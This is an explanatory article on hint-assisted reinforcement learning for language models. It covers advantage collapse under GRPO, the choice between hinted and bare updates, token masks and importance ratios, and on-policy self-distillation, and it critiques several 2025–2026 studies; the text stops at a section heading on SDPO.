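# Hint-assisted training and self-improving feedback loops in reinforcement learning for language models

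## What is hint-assisted training, and what problem does it address?

Hint-assisted training is a form of reinforcement learning in which a language model practises hard tasks with extra help in its prompt. The aim is for the model to later do as well without the help. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. This works well on tasks the model already solves occasionally. If the model never solves a task, there is no good attempt to make more likely, and hints are one way to help it produce one. Most of the research is on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

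### One hard problem

*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a competition problem, which is to find the sum of all whole-number bases b above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. In base b these numerals stand for b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, the first divides the second exactly when b + 7 divides 56. With b above 9, b + 7 must be 28 or 56, so b is 21 or 49 and the answer is 70. The algebra is simple, but a small model can expand 97 wrongly, conclude that no base works, and repeat the mistake. Suppose the model fails all eight of its attempts. Someone then adds a line to the prompt telling it to write both numerals in terms of b and cancel the b, and a few of the next eight attempts reach 70.

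The model being trained is called the *policy*. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), based on the problem and the text so far. Drawing one token at a time until the answer is complete produces a *rollout*, one full attempt at the problem. A *verifier* is a program that compares the final answer with the correct one, 70, and returns a *reward* of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

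If a single rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent rollouts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model's *pass@k* is the share of tasks in a set that it solves at least once in k attempts. Eight failures on a task don't prove that p is zero. A model with p = 0.01 fails eight times in a row about 92% of the time, and even 32 attempts give it only a 28% chance of at least one success.

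The hint works by shifting the policy's probabilities, and the usual measure of such a shift is the *KL divergence*. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, write it out for two next-token distributions P and Q as a sum over every token v in the vocabulary:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) )

Say a rollout has reached "9b + 7 =". With the hint, the policy gives probability 0.8 to the token that starts the cancellation and 0.2 to some other token. Without the hint, it gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The KL divergence of the hinted distribution from the unhinted one is 0.8 ln 8 + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. Swapping the two distributions gives about 1.15, so the order matters. The value is zero only when the distributions are identical. Some training methods use KL divergence as a penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point, and others train an unhinted model to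 shrink its divergence from a hinted one.

### Why eight failures teach nothing

Many hint methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which draws a group of G rollouts for the same task and scores each against the others. The score, or *advantage*, is the reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation s:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training then raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and s is about 0.33, so the successful rollout has a large advantage of about +2.65 and each failure has one of about −0.38.

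If all eight attempts fail, the mean reward is 0, so every difference rᵢ − r̄ and every advantage is 0, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight succeed, because every reward equals the mean of 1. This is called *advantage collapse*. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) doesn't divide by s, but its advantages collapse too because the numerator is already zero. Liao and colleagues attribute the collapse to finite sampling, since the policy may well have room to improve on the problem, but eight identical rewards carry no information about which direction to update it in.

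A group is useful, then, only if it is mixed. All G rollouts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, which leaves

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

as the chance of a mixed group. For G = 8 and p = 0.01 that is about 8%. For p = 0.3 it is about 94%. A hint that lifts the success rate from one in a hundred to three in ten therefore makes usable groups twelve times as frequent, even though the model still fails most of the time. When p is very small the expression is roughly G times p. It peaks at p = 0.5 and falls off symmetrically, so at p = 0.99 it is back to 8%. A hint that gives away the whole answer can waste a group as thoroughly as no hint at all.

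The share of problems wasted depends heavily on the model and the data. Qu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on the DAPO-Math-17K collection, and it produced a correct rollout within 32 attempts on fewer than half of the problems. When Liao and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on another collection, only 1.3% of the problems never got a correct rollout during training. For the weaker Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the figure was 40.2%. The two studies also count unsolved problems differently, since a model that improves during training gets many more than 32 chances. Qu and colleagues warn that cutting off long rollouts can make easy problems look hard.

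*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares two GRPO variants at many points in training and finds a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt fails and relative performance. A negative correlation is expected because weak models fail more often, so it can't show that losing these problems holds a model back.

### What counts as a hint

A *hint* is text added to a task during training that makes success more likely and is absent when people use the model. *Privileged information* is the broader term for anything available during training but not during use, such as a reference solution, an error message, or a hint made from either. Adding a hint doesn't change the verifier or the reward. The correct answer to the base-b problem is still 70, and a hinted rollout that gives any other answer still gets a reward of 0.

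Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Hint-Based RLVR* (the initials stand for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), classify dozens of methods by the kind of hint they use. A coarser grouping, with invented examples for the base-b problem, looks like this:

| Kind of hint | What it might be here |
|---|---|
| Solution prefix | The opening of a correct solution: 17 means b + 7, 97 means 9b + 7 |
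| Worked solution | The full derivation, down to 70 |
| Abstract strategy | Put both numerals in terms of b and look for a combination that removes it |
| Error feedback | An earlier attempt found no valid base, which is wrong; check how it expanded 97 |
| General instruction | Define each symbol before calculating, and test every candidate against the conditions |

Qu and colleagues use prefixes of human-written solutions. They cut each solution at several evenly spaced points and keep the shortest prefix from which the model succeeds at least once. Other methods show the model only the final answer and leave it to work out how to get there. In programming, the feedback can be the error trace from running the model's own code. General instructions, such as checklists of what a good answer contains and stored notes on useful skills, have the practical advantage of applying to many tasks,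 whereas a solution prefix helps with only one problem.

Hints differ in how much of the problem they solve for the model. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, contrast the advice to try factoring an expression with a hint that states that x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3). The second hint performs the critical step, and a model that succeeds because of it may have learned little that it can use without the hint. To make the amount of help adjustable, Liao and colleagues have the model read the reference solution and write hints for itself at three levels of detail. For the base-b problem, the mildest hint suggests converting the numerals to ordinary integers, the middle one points to a combination in which b cancels, and the strongest carries out the subtraction and leaves only the divisors to list. According to Zhang and colleagues, partial solutions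 help most directly on hard problems but constrain the model's exploration, while abstract guidance leaves it freer to explore but may be too weak.

In Liao and colleagues' runs, hints cut the share of problems that never produced a correct rollout from 40.2% to 30.0% for the Llama model, and from 1.3% to 1.0% for Qwen3-4B. Hints therefore helped more with the Llama model, which failed on far more problems under GRPO. Some of the improvement may come from extra attempts, because the method also draws new rollouts each time it strengthens a hint.

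### What else people do about all-failed groups

The obvious remedy is to sample more rollouts per problem, which works if p is small but not tiny. The compute required rises quickly as p falls. At p = 0.01, a group needs about 280 rollouts to reach the 94% chance of a mixed result that eight rollouts give at p = 0.3. Some methods reduce the compute by directing the extra rollouts to problems near the edge of the model's ability. Neither approach helps when p is effectively zero.

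With filtering, the trainer discards groups with identical rewards and draws other problems in their place. This saves computation but, as Liao and colleagues note, tilts training towards easier material. It also does nothing to make the hard problems easier for the model. *No Prompt Left Behind* proposes keeping these groups and extracting a signal from them, using the policy's uncertainty over its next tokens to shape the advantages. This may well make better use of the data, but a group of eight failures contains no correct attempt to reinforce. Xia and colleagues judge that methods of this sort cannot create a signal where the model has practically no chance of success.

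Some methods order training problems by difficulty, starting with easier ones as a human teacher would. Qu and colleagues tested a related idea by training on a mixture of 256 hard problems and 256 easy ones with a success rate of about 30%. The mixture sped up early progress on the hard problems, but performance on them then levelled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. They attribute this to *ray interference*, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving tasks that already yield reward at the expense of tasks that don't yet. In a smaller experiment with two problems, a closely related easy problem helped slightly with learning the hard one, while an unrelated easy problem slowed it badly. These experiments tested mixtures on one small model, so the results may not apply to a strict progression from easy to hard.

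The same researchers tried rewarding the policy for less predictable token choices, hoping it would find something new by chance. The share of solvable problems barely changed, and the policy's outputs became increasingly random.

Liao and colleagues also tested training models to copy reference solutions, using ones from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 17.8% to 8.2% for the Llama model and from 65.8% to 41.5% for Qwen3-4B. They reported only one training recipe, so it is hard to say how much of the drop was caused by copying itself. But Qu and colleagues reported a similar problem with human-written solutions. A model that trains on them for long enough memorises them and then explores too little in later reinforcement learning. With a hint, the model still writes its own rollout, in its own style, and learns from that.

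### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than language models. Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, proposed that a teacher should supply explanations, comments and comparisons along with the training examples. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of a program that must recognise cancer from the pixels of a biopsy image, but can also use a pathologist's written report during training. The report is the privileged information. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, summarises a 2009 experiment that paired small images of the digits 5 and 8 with an expert's poetic descriptions, converted into 21 numerical features such as stability and aggressiveness. The programs were support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary, and the privileged information helped them estimate how badly each hard-to-separate example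 would violate that boundary.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied hints to language model reasoning. They had GPT-J answer questions with written reasoning and kept the reasoning that reached the correct answer. For each question it got wrong, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They then deleted the answer from the prompt, trained the original model on both sets of reasoning as if it had needed no help, and repeated the process with the improved model. They used hints because a loop that learns only from successes learns nothing from failures and eventually stops solving new problems, a problem GRPO later had too. Hints raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, from 68.8% to 72.5%. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, they raised it only from 10.1% to 10.7%, perhaps because they added reasoning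 for only 0.5% of the training problems. On two-digit addition, one round with hints raised accuracy from under 1% to 32%.

*Context distillation* trains a model to behave as if its prompt still contained text that has been removed. In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) gave one copy of a model a task's instructions and examples, then trained a second copy without them to reduce the token-by-token KL divergence between the two. On ten language tasks, the second copy's score on Rouge-L, a measure of overlap with reference answers, rose from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the copy with the instructions. Training closed about three quarters of the gap, but the second copy started so low because its prompt didn't identify the task. Learning which task to perform is much easier than learning to solve a problem the model has always failed. Snell and colleagues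 also trained a model to add eight-digit numbers without writing out the steps, which is closer to acquiring a skill. In on-policy self-distillation, the copy without the hint writes the attempt and the copy with the hint scores each token. Robert and Qader trace that method back through this kind of self-teaching to the 2009 work on privileged information.

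## How is a model trained so that it no longer needs the hint?

All hint methods generate practice rollouts with the hint in the prompt. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better rollouts more likely. Some methods keep the hint in the prompt during this update and rely on the skill carrying over to prompts without it. Others remove the hint before the update, so that the model learns to write the same rollouts without it.

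### The two update rules

Let x be the task, h the hint, and π(τ | x, h) the probability that the policy writes rollout τ when its prompt contains both. The policy writes G rollouts with the hint, and GRPO gives each one an advantage Aᵢ. The parameters then move along one of two gradients, where ∇ stands for the direction that raises a quantity fastest:

Hinted update: (1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(τᵢ | x, h)

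Bare update: (1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(τᵢ | x)

The rollouts, rewards and advantages are the same in both. Only the prompt inside the logarithm differs.

In the earlier base-b problem, suppose the hint is to cancel the b and one rollout in eight reaches 70. The hinted update makes that derivation more likely when the model is given both the problem and the hint. It does not directly train the model on the problem alone, but some of the improvement may carry over because the same parameters handle both prompts. The bare update makes the derivation more likely given the problem alone. Zelikman and colleagues used much the same update in STaR, but only on successful attempts.

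Xia and colleagues use the hinted update and describe it as a design principle that hint methods share. However, several methods do not follow it, and an experiment supports each approach.

### The case for keeping the hint

The argument for the hinted update comes from how policy gradients work. With a prompt c, the policy's success rate is the sum of π(τ | c) R(τ) over all possible rollouts, where R is the reward. Since ∇π equals π ∇ log π, the gradient of the success rate is

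∇p(c) = Σ π(τ | c) R(τ) ∇ log π(τ | c)

This is an average over rollouts that the policy writes when it sees c, so a program can estimate it by sampling. The estimate is valid only if the same c is used for sampling and inside the logarithm. Training that meets this condition is *on-policy*. The hinted update is on-policy and, apart from GRPO's rescaling of rewards, estimates the gradient of the hinted success rate. The bare update samples with one prompt and differentiates with another, so it follows the gradient of neither success rate. Liao and colleagues make this argument and add that such updates are markedly less stable when rewards are rare.

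SAGE has the model attempt each problem without help. If every rollout fails, the model writes itself a hint, following instructions never to reveal the final answer. The program appends the weakest hint to the problem after the words "Here is a hint to help you" and samples a new group of rollouts. It moves to a stronger hint only if that group fails too. All rollouts in a group share one hint, so GRPO compares attempts at the same version of the problem, and the hint stays in the prompt for the update. SAGE-Light, a variant that uses less compute, skips the repeated attempts and strengthens a problem's hint when the success rate on the previous pass through the data fell below 35%.

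Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, without hints, came out as follows. The training times are for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.8% | 37.8% | 65.8% | – |
| GRPO | 21.9% | 41.1% | 68.7% | 1.0× |
| SAGE-Light | 23.0% | 41.9% | 68.9% | 1.2× |
| SAGE | 23.9% | 42.3% | 70.0% | 2.3× |

SAGE beats GRPO by a modest 2.0, 1.2 and 1.3 points, but takes more than twice as long to train. Liao and colleagues gave both methods the same number of training steps, so SAGE used more computing. SAGE-Light is closer to GRPO in the computing it uses, which makes the comparison fairer, and its lead ranges from 1.1 points on the Llama model down to 0.2 on Qwen3-4B. For every method, they also reported the checkpoint with the best average, which probably inflates all the trained models' scores a little.

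They then compared the two update rules by training Qwen3-4B on 4,500 very hard problems, for which earlier training had produced no correct rollouts. Both rules used the same sampling procedure. The hinted update reached 59.2% and the bare update 56.5%. Training without hints reached 54.1%, barely above the untrained model's 53.3%. These scores are lower than those in the table because the answers had a tighter length limit.

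In another run from the same experiment, every training problem came with a medium-strength hint, so the model never practised without one. It still scored 58.3% on the unhinted benchmarks. For this model and these hints, training with hints clearly taught skills that carried over to problems without them.

### The case for deleting it

*P²O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Its hints are general instruction templates, which an automatic prompt search produces and improves during training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 mathematics problems twice, once with the bare update, which they call context distillation, and once with the template left in the update. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 65.2% with the bare update and 55.6% with the template left in. Plain GRPO scored 60.5%, so in this comparison the hinted update was worse than using no hints.

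Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's dependence on the template. The model gets better at solving problems that come with a template, but loses much of that improvement when the template is removed. This is plausible, but they didn't report the retrained model's accuracy with the template, which would have shown whether the model had learned the skill but could use it only with the template, or had never learned it.

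The evidence that the hinted update did worse than GRPO is also weaker than it looks. The 60.5% comes from GRPO with six rollouts per problem, but GRPO scored 56.4% with eight and 57.0% with twelve. Extra rollouts shouldn't lower the score by four points, so separate runs probably differ by several points through chance. The hinted update came within a point of the eight-rollout run, which is the one that matches P²O's total sampling budget. The 9.6-point gap between the two update rules is less likely to be due to chance, since it is more than twice the spread among the GRPO runs.

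### What the bare update costs

The drawback of the bare update is that the text the model samples with a hint differs from the text it would write without one. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the problem asks for the radius of the smallest sphere that can hold four spheres of radius 1. Without a template, the model rests one sphere on top of three others and answers 1 + √2. Given a template that includes a ratio for the regular tetrahedron and advice to consider regular polyhedra, the model finds the correct radius, 1 + √6/2, but its solution also contains remarks about what the template suggests. Under the bare update, training on a successful rollout like this teaches the model to cite a template that isn't in its prompt.

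Suppose one such token has probability 0.9 with the hint and 0.0005 without it. The model computes each token's probability p from a raw score called a *logit*, and the gradient of log p with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − p. For each unit of advantage, the hinted update therefore pushes this token's logit up by 0.1, while the bare update pushes it up by 0.9995, about ten times as much. The bare update pushes hardest on the tokens that depend most on the hint. Some of these tokens may express the insight the model was missing, and others refer to text it can't see.

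Failed rollouts cause a related problem when they contain the token. The bare update then lowers the token's probability with nearly full force, even though the model would hardly ever have written it without the hint.

The standard correction for sampling from the wrong distribution is *importance sampling*, which multiplies each rollout's contribution by its probability under the intended prompt divided by its probability under the prompt actually used. For a rollout whose probability differs only at this one token, the weight is 0.0005/0.9, or about 0.00056. The corrected estimate is unbiased, but the rollout has almost no effect on it. The model would write the rollout about 1,800 times less often without the hint, which is why it needed one. Any method that uses the bare update must therefore compromise between full correction, which removes nearly all of the training signal, and no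 correction, which trains hardest on the text the model is least likely to write without the hint.

Xia and colleagues call the log of the inverse ratio *hint reliance*:

log π(τ | x, h) − log π(τ | x)

The token above adds ln 1,800, or about 7.5, to the hint reliance of its rollout. A token that is equally likely with and without the hint adds nothing.

### Limiting the mismatch

Lu and colleagues' answer is to leave out the worst tokens. Their *Context Ratio Mask* compares the probability of each token yₜ, given the text before it, with and without the template:

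cₜ = π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) / π(yₜ | x, h, y₍<t₎)

A token counts towards the update only if this ratio is between 0.01 and 10. The example token has a ratio of 0.00056, so the mask drops it, but the model still trains on the rest of the rollout as usual. A token whose probability is 0.9 with the hint and 0.2 without it has a ratio of 0.22, so the mask keeps it.

*Beacon* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) uses a softer correction for a vision-language model that can run code to crop, enhance and measure images. When all eight of the model's attempts at a problem fail, a stronger model extracts a hint from a correct solution it has already worked out, leaving out the answer. The update uses the problem without the hint, but multiplies each token's contribution by the same kind of ratio, the token's current probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint at sampling time. GRPO's ordinary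 clipping then limits the effect of tokens whose ratio differs from 1 by more than 20%. In a failed rollout, clipping removes the contribution of any token with a ratio below 0.8.

The next table shows how strongly each approach pushes up the logit of a token in a successful rollout, per unit of advantage, at the start of an update. In every row, the token has probability 0.9 with the hint.

| Probability without the hint | Hinted update | Bare update | Bare update with P²O's mask | Bare update with Beacon's ratio |
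|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 0.0005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.0006 |

The hinted column is constant because that update doesn't use the bare task. The mask keeps the full update for moderately surprising tokens and removes it for tokens past a threshold. Beacon's ratio shrinks the update steadily as tokens become more surprising, so training is gentler, but the model also learns less from the steps that the hint made possible.

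Lu and colleagues tested the mask in eight settings, combining two model sizes, two training sets and two sources of feedback for the prompt search. It improved the 8-billion-parameter model's results by 2.4 to 3.4 points in every setting. Its effect on the 4-billion-parameter model ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.3, and averaged about zero. The 65.2% in their comparison of update rules came from a run of the smaller model without the mask, so the mask doesn't explain the bare update's win there.

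They suggest that filtering helps only when a model is strong enough to use the remaining signal. Their results are at least as consistent with the unmasked update damaging the larger model. The 8B model finished below the 4B model in three of the four settings without the mask, and above it in three of the four with the mask. Two model sizes aren't enough to tell whether the trend continues.

The choice of bounds also matters. Tighter bounds removed tokens the model could have learned from, and looser ones allowed the extreme ratios that Lu and colleagues blame for a collapse late in training. Because they selected each run's best checkpoint on held-out problems, a collapse in the final epochs may barely affect the accuracy figures. It would be a greater risk for someone training a model without such checks.

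There is less evidence for Beacon's version. Adding hints raised average accuracy on 13 visual benchmarks from 57.1% to 57.6% under ordinary GRPO, and from 57.8% to 59.0% when training also used a reward that discouraged unnecessary tool use. In both comparisons, hinted problems also got extra rollouts, and Wang and colleagues don't compare their update with the hinted one.

Other designs limit the mismatch in different ways. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) also computes the gradient on the bare task, but its hints give only abstract strategy, and a coefficient shrinks the update when a group's rollouts look likely to destabilise training. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) replaces some of the failed unhinted rollouts with correct hinted ones and divides by the hinted probability, much as Beacon does. Liao and colleagues object to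 mixing hinted and unhinted attempts in one group, because the group's mean reward then no longer measures the difficulty of any single prompt. This objection is weaker for the bare update, which treats every rollout as an attempt at the same bare task. Lu and colleagues gave different templates to rollouts in the same group and scored a point higher than with one shared template.

### Taking the hint away gradually

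With the hinted update, the trainer can also make the hint smaller over time, so that what the model learns at each stage only has to transfer to a prompt with slightly less help. For the base-b problem, the prompt might at first contain the expansions of both numerals and the subtraction that cancels b, later only the expansions, and finally no hint. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) do this in *QuestA* by adding partial solutions to the prompts of hard problems and shortening the solutions as training goes on.

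It is hard to choose when to shorten the hints. Advantage collapse returns if the trainer cuts too much too soon, because every attempt then fails, or waits too long, because every attempt then succeeds.

On every pass, SAGE first gives the model the problem without a hint and adds one only if all eight attempts fail, so hints stop when the model starts solving the problem alone rather than on a fixed timetable. In the Llama run, fewer problems in each batch needed a hint as training went on, which Liao and colleagues take as a sign that the model was getting stronger. They are probably right, given the benchmark gains, but 500 batches of 128 problems go through a set of 15,000 more than four times, so some of the decline may come from the model remembering particular problems.

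Adapting the hints added 0.9 points on the very hard problems, where SAGE scored 59.2% and the run that gave every problem a medium hint throughout scored 58.3%. Those 0.9 points are a small part of SAGE's roughly five-point gain over training without hints.

Other schedules set the amount of help according to each problem's difficulty, as *ADHint* (2025) does with solution prefixes. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) tested hints on recommendation tasks, where the model generates the item to suggest. Short hints whose length was fixed before training did better on most measures than hints whose length was recalculated as the model learned, though recalculation did slightly better on a few measures of only the top suggestions. The proposed reason is that recalculation makes the training objective shift as the model changes. Recommending products is very different from multi-step mathematics,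 so this result mostly shows that a fading schedule needs to be tested separately on each kind of task.

### Why the experiments disagree

Liao and colleagues found the hinted update 2.7 points better, and Lu and colleagues found it 9.6 points worse. Both used similar mathematics benchmarks and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, though different versions. Chance could account for much of the 2.7-point gap if Liao and colleagues' runs vary as much as Lu and colleagues' GRPO runs seem to. It is much less likely to explain the 9.6-point gap.

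The type of hint looks like the best explanation for the difference between SAGE and P²O. P²O typically ends up with 15 to 25 templates that serve thousands of problems, so the same text appears in the prompt repeatedly. Under the hinted update, a model could learn to do better only when that text is present. This is less likely with SAGE, which writes a new hint for each problem from its reference solution.

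The same difference could explain why the bare update did poorly with SAGE's hints. A hint drawn from the reference solution contains facts about one problem, and a rollout that uses them may take a step that nothing in the bare problem suggests. Training the model to take such steps without the hint is close to training it to guess. General advice on method is easier to learn because the model can apply it to problems it has never seen. The division isn't clean, though, since the sphere template mixed general advice with a very specific numerical fact.

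The share of hinted rollouts also differed. Liao and colleagues ran their comparison only on problems the model had never solved, so hints, and the mismatch that comes with them, affected a large part of the training. P²O uses templates only on its hard problems, which made up about 40% of the training set after the first epoch in one run. The ordinary rollouts on the remaining problems may have kept the bare update stable.

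Lack of unhinted practice is a less convincing explanation for the dependency Lu and colleagues describe. The SAGE run with a medium hint on every problem included no unhinted practice, yet the model's accuracy without hints still rose five points over the untrained model. P²O does differ from SAGE in how it schedules practice, since it adds a template to every attempt at a hard problem in the next epoch, whereas SAGE otherwise always tries the problem without a hint first.

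None of these studies separates the possible causes. Doing so would require testing both kinds of hint under both update rules, on the same model and problems, with several runs of each combination to measure chance variation. Liao and colleagues tested the bare update without a mask or an importance ratio, so it is unknown whether either would have closed their 2.7-point gap. Lu and colleagues compared the two rules only on models up to 4B, the size at which their mask made no consistent difference. It is therefore also unknown whether the hinted update would still perform so much worse on the 8B model, where the bare update seems to do real damage without a mask.

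## How can a model that sees the hint teach the same model that does not?

In the methods so far, the policy writes its rollouts with the hint in the prompt, and the trainer has to handle the mismatch when the hint is removed. On-policy self-distillation uses the hint only to evaluate rollouts. One copy of the model, the *student*, attempts the task without the hint. Another copy, the *teacher*, is no more capable but reads that attempt with the hint in its prompt. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

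### The procedure

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, use a full reference solution as the hint and call their version OPSD. A training step on a problem x with reference solution y* goes as follows:

1. The student receives x alone and writes a rollout ŷ of at most 1,024 tokens.
2. The program gives the teacher x, y* and a request to solve the problem in its own way after reading the solution, followed by the student's rollout.
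3. The teacher writes nothing. One pass over this text yields its probability for every possible next token at every position, and another pass yields the student's.
4. The program measures the gap between the two distributions at each position, averages the gaps, and adjusts the student's parameters to shrink the average. The teacher keeps the model's original parameters.

For a rollout of N tokens, where ŷ₍<n₎ is the text before position n, the loss is

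L = (1/N) Σₙ KL( p_T(· | x, y*, ŷ₍<n₎) ‖ p_S(· | x, ŷ₍<n₎) )

This formula has no reward. OPSD doesn't use a verifier, and as Zhao and colleagues point out, the short rollouts usually stop before the student reaches an answer that a verifier could check.

### One position with three tokens

Suppose the student is working on the base-b problem and has written that b + 7 must divide 9b + 7. Suppose also that its vocabulary has only three tokens. "Subtract" begins the short derivation that removes b, and "divide" begins a polynomial long division that reaches the same result. "Test" begins trying bases one by one, and the student usually stops before reaching 21.

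| Token | Teacher | Student | Teacher × ln(teacher / student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtract | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| divide | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| test | 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.12 |

The last column sums to a KL divergence of about 1.00. The derivative of this divergence with respect to a token's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. A training step therefore raises the logit of "subtract" by 0.50 and that of "divide" by 0.05, and lowers that of "test" by 0.55, each times the learning rate.

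These pushes are the same whichever token the student wrote. If all eight of its attempts continued with "test" and failed, GRPO would provide no learning signal, but this loss would still make "subtract" more likely.

### Forward and reverse KL

The calculation above uses *forward* KL, which weights each log ratio by the teacher's probability. *Reverse* KL swaps the two distributions and weights by the student's. For the same position it comes to 1.27, and it pushes the logits differently:

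| Token | Push under forward KL | Push under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| subtract | +0.50 | +0.31 |
| divide | +0.05 | +0.43 |
| test | −0.55 | −0.73 |

Forward KL pushes the student hardest towards "subtract", the good option it rarely uses, while reverse KL pushes it hardest towards "divide", a good option it already uses about as often as the teacher does. According to Robert and Qader, forward KL generally makes the student cover everything that is likely under the teacher, whereas reverse KL makes it concentrate on one option, which can reduce variety.

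A student that could set every probability freely would end up matching the teacher whichever direction was used. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt and trains for a limited number of steps, so the direction can matter.

Forward KL led reverse KL by about six percentage points after both 50 and 100 steps in the one comparison Zhao and colleagues report, which used Qwen3-1.7B and the 30 questions of the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Accuracy started at 36.7%. At the two checkpoints, it was 43.9% and 41.1% with forward KL, 37.5% and 35.0% with reverse KL, and 36.9% and 39.0% with the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. These results cover only one small model and one short test.

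### Compared with a single reward

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, show that self-distillation with reverse KL is a policy gradient in which every possible token v at every position t has its own advantage:

Aₜ(v) = log π(v | x, f, y₍<t₎) − log π(v | x, y₍<t₎)

Here f is the text that only the teacher receives. In the example, the self-distillation advantages are +1.79 for "subtract", +0.15 for "divide" and −2.48 for "test". GRPO instead gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, including the correct algebra before the mistake. The self-distillation advantages, summed over the tokens the student wrote, equal the rollout's hint reliance, so hint reliance serves as a kind of reward in this method.

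OPSD also generates far less text. For each problem, Zhao and colleagues' GRPO runs sampled eight rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens each, or up to 128,000 in total, while OPSD generated at most 1,024. Raising OPSD's limit to 4,096 tokens did not consistently improve results. Zhao and colleagues suggest that early tokens matter more because they determine which approach the student takes, and that later tokens become easy for the teacher to predict from the preceding text.

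The saving comes from short rollouts and fewer steps. With equal budgets, an OPSD step on Qwen3-8B takes 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step takes 11.2, according to figures that Robert and Qader cite. Hübotter and colleagues found only a small overhead for their own version, which compares the student's 100 most likely tokens at each position instead of the whole vocabulary of about 150,000.

A dense signal can still mostly concern style. When Zhao and colleagues sorted tokens by type, the average divergence on Qwen3-1.7B was 0.85 for style words such as "wait" and "therefore", but only 0.14 for mathematical terms. So they cap how much any one vocabulary entry can add to the loss at a position, which prevented a collapse in accuracy on AIME 2024. However, an entry above the cap no longer pulls the student towards it, so the cap helps only if the entries that exceed it are mostly style. With a cap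 of 0.5, the example above would lose its push towards "subtract", the most useful part of the teacher's signal.

### OPSD: learning from a reference solution

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They tested the models on three competitions, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, with 12 attempts at each question. The table shows average accuracy across the three. The "best single checkpoint" column shows the highest average that any one checkpoint reached, calculated from the published scores.

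| Model | Untrained | GRPO, best scores | OPSD, end of training | OPSD, best single checkpoint | OPSD, best score on each test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 62.8% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.3% | 64.8% |

Zhao and colleagues claim that OPSD matches or beats GRPO based on the last column, which combines scores from different checkpoints. The 4B model peaked at step 25 on one test, step 50 on another and step 75 on the third, so no single checkpoint averaged 63.6%. At the end of training, OPSD is clearly ahead of GRPO only on the smallest model, and the 4B model scores just 0.2 points higher than it did before training. On the two larger models, OPSD's best single checkpoints roughly match GRPO's best scores, which is still a good result for so few generated tokens.

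GRPO was also at a disadvantage on this training set. Within 100 steps, advantage collapse left more than half of its batches without a training signal. A set with more problems of medium difficulty would probably have suited it better.

Training the models to copy the same reference solutions lowered their averages by 1.3 to 2.6 points, so OPSD does get something from the solutions that copying doesn't. But some of the gain may come from another difference between teacher and student. Zhao and colleagues switched on Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, for the teacher but not for the student.

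Other researchers have had worse results with models that reason at length. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) tests five Qwen3 and OLMo models on the same three competitions and finds that self-distillation with privileged information cut accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't help when a problem is so hard that the model can't follow the solution, because the teacher then has nothing useful to pass on.

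### SDPO: learning from feedback

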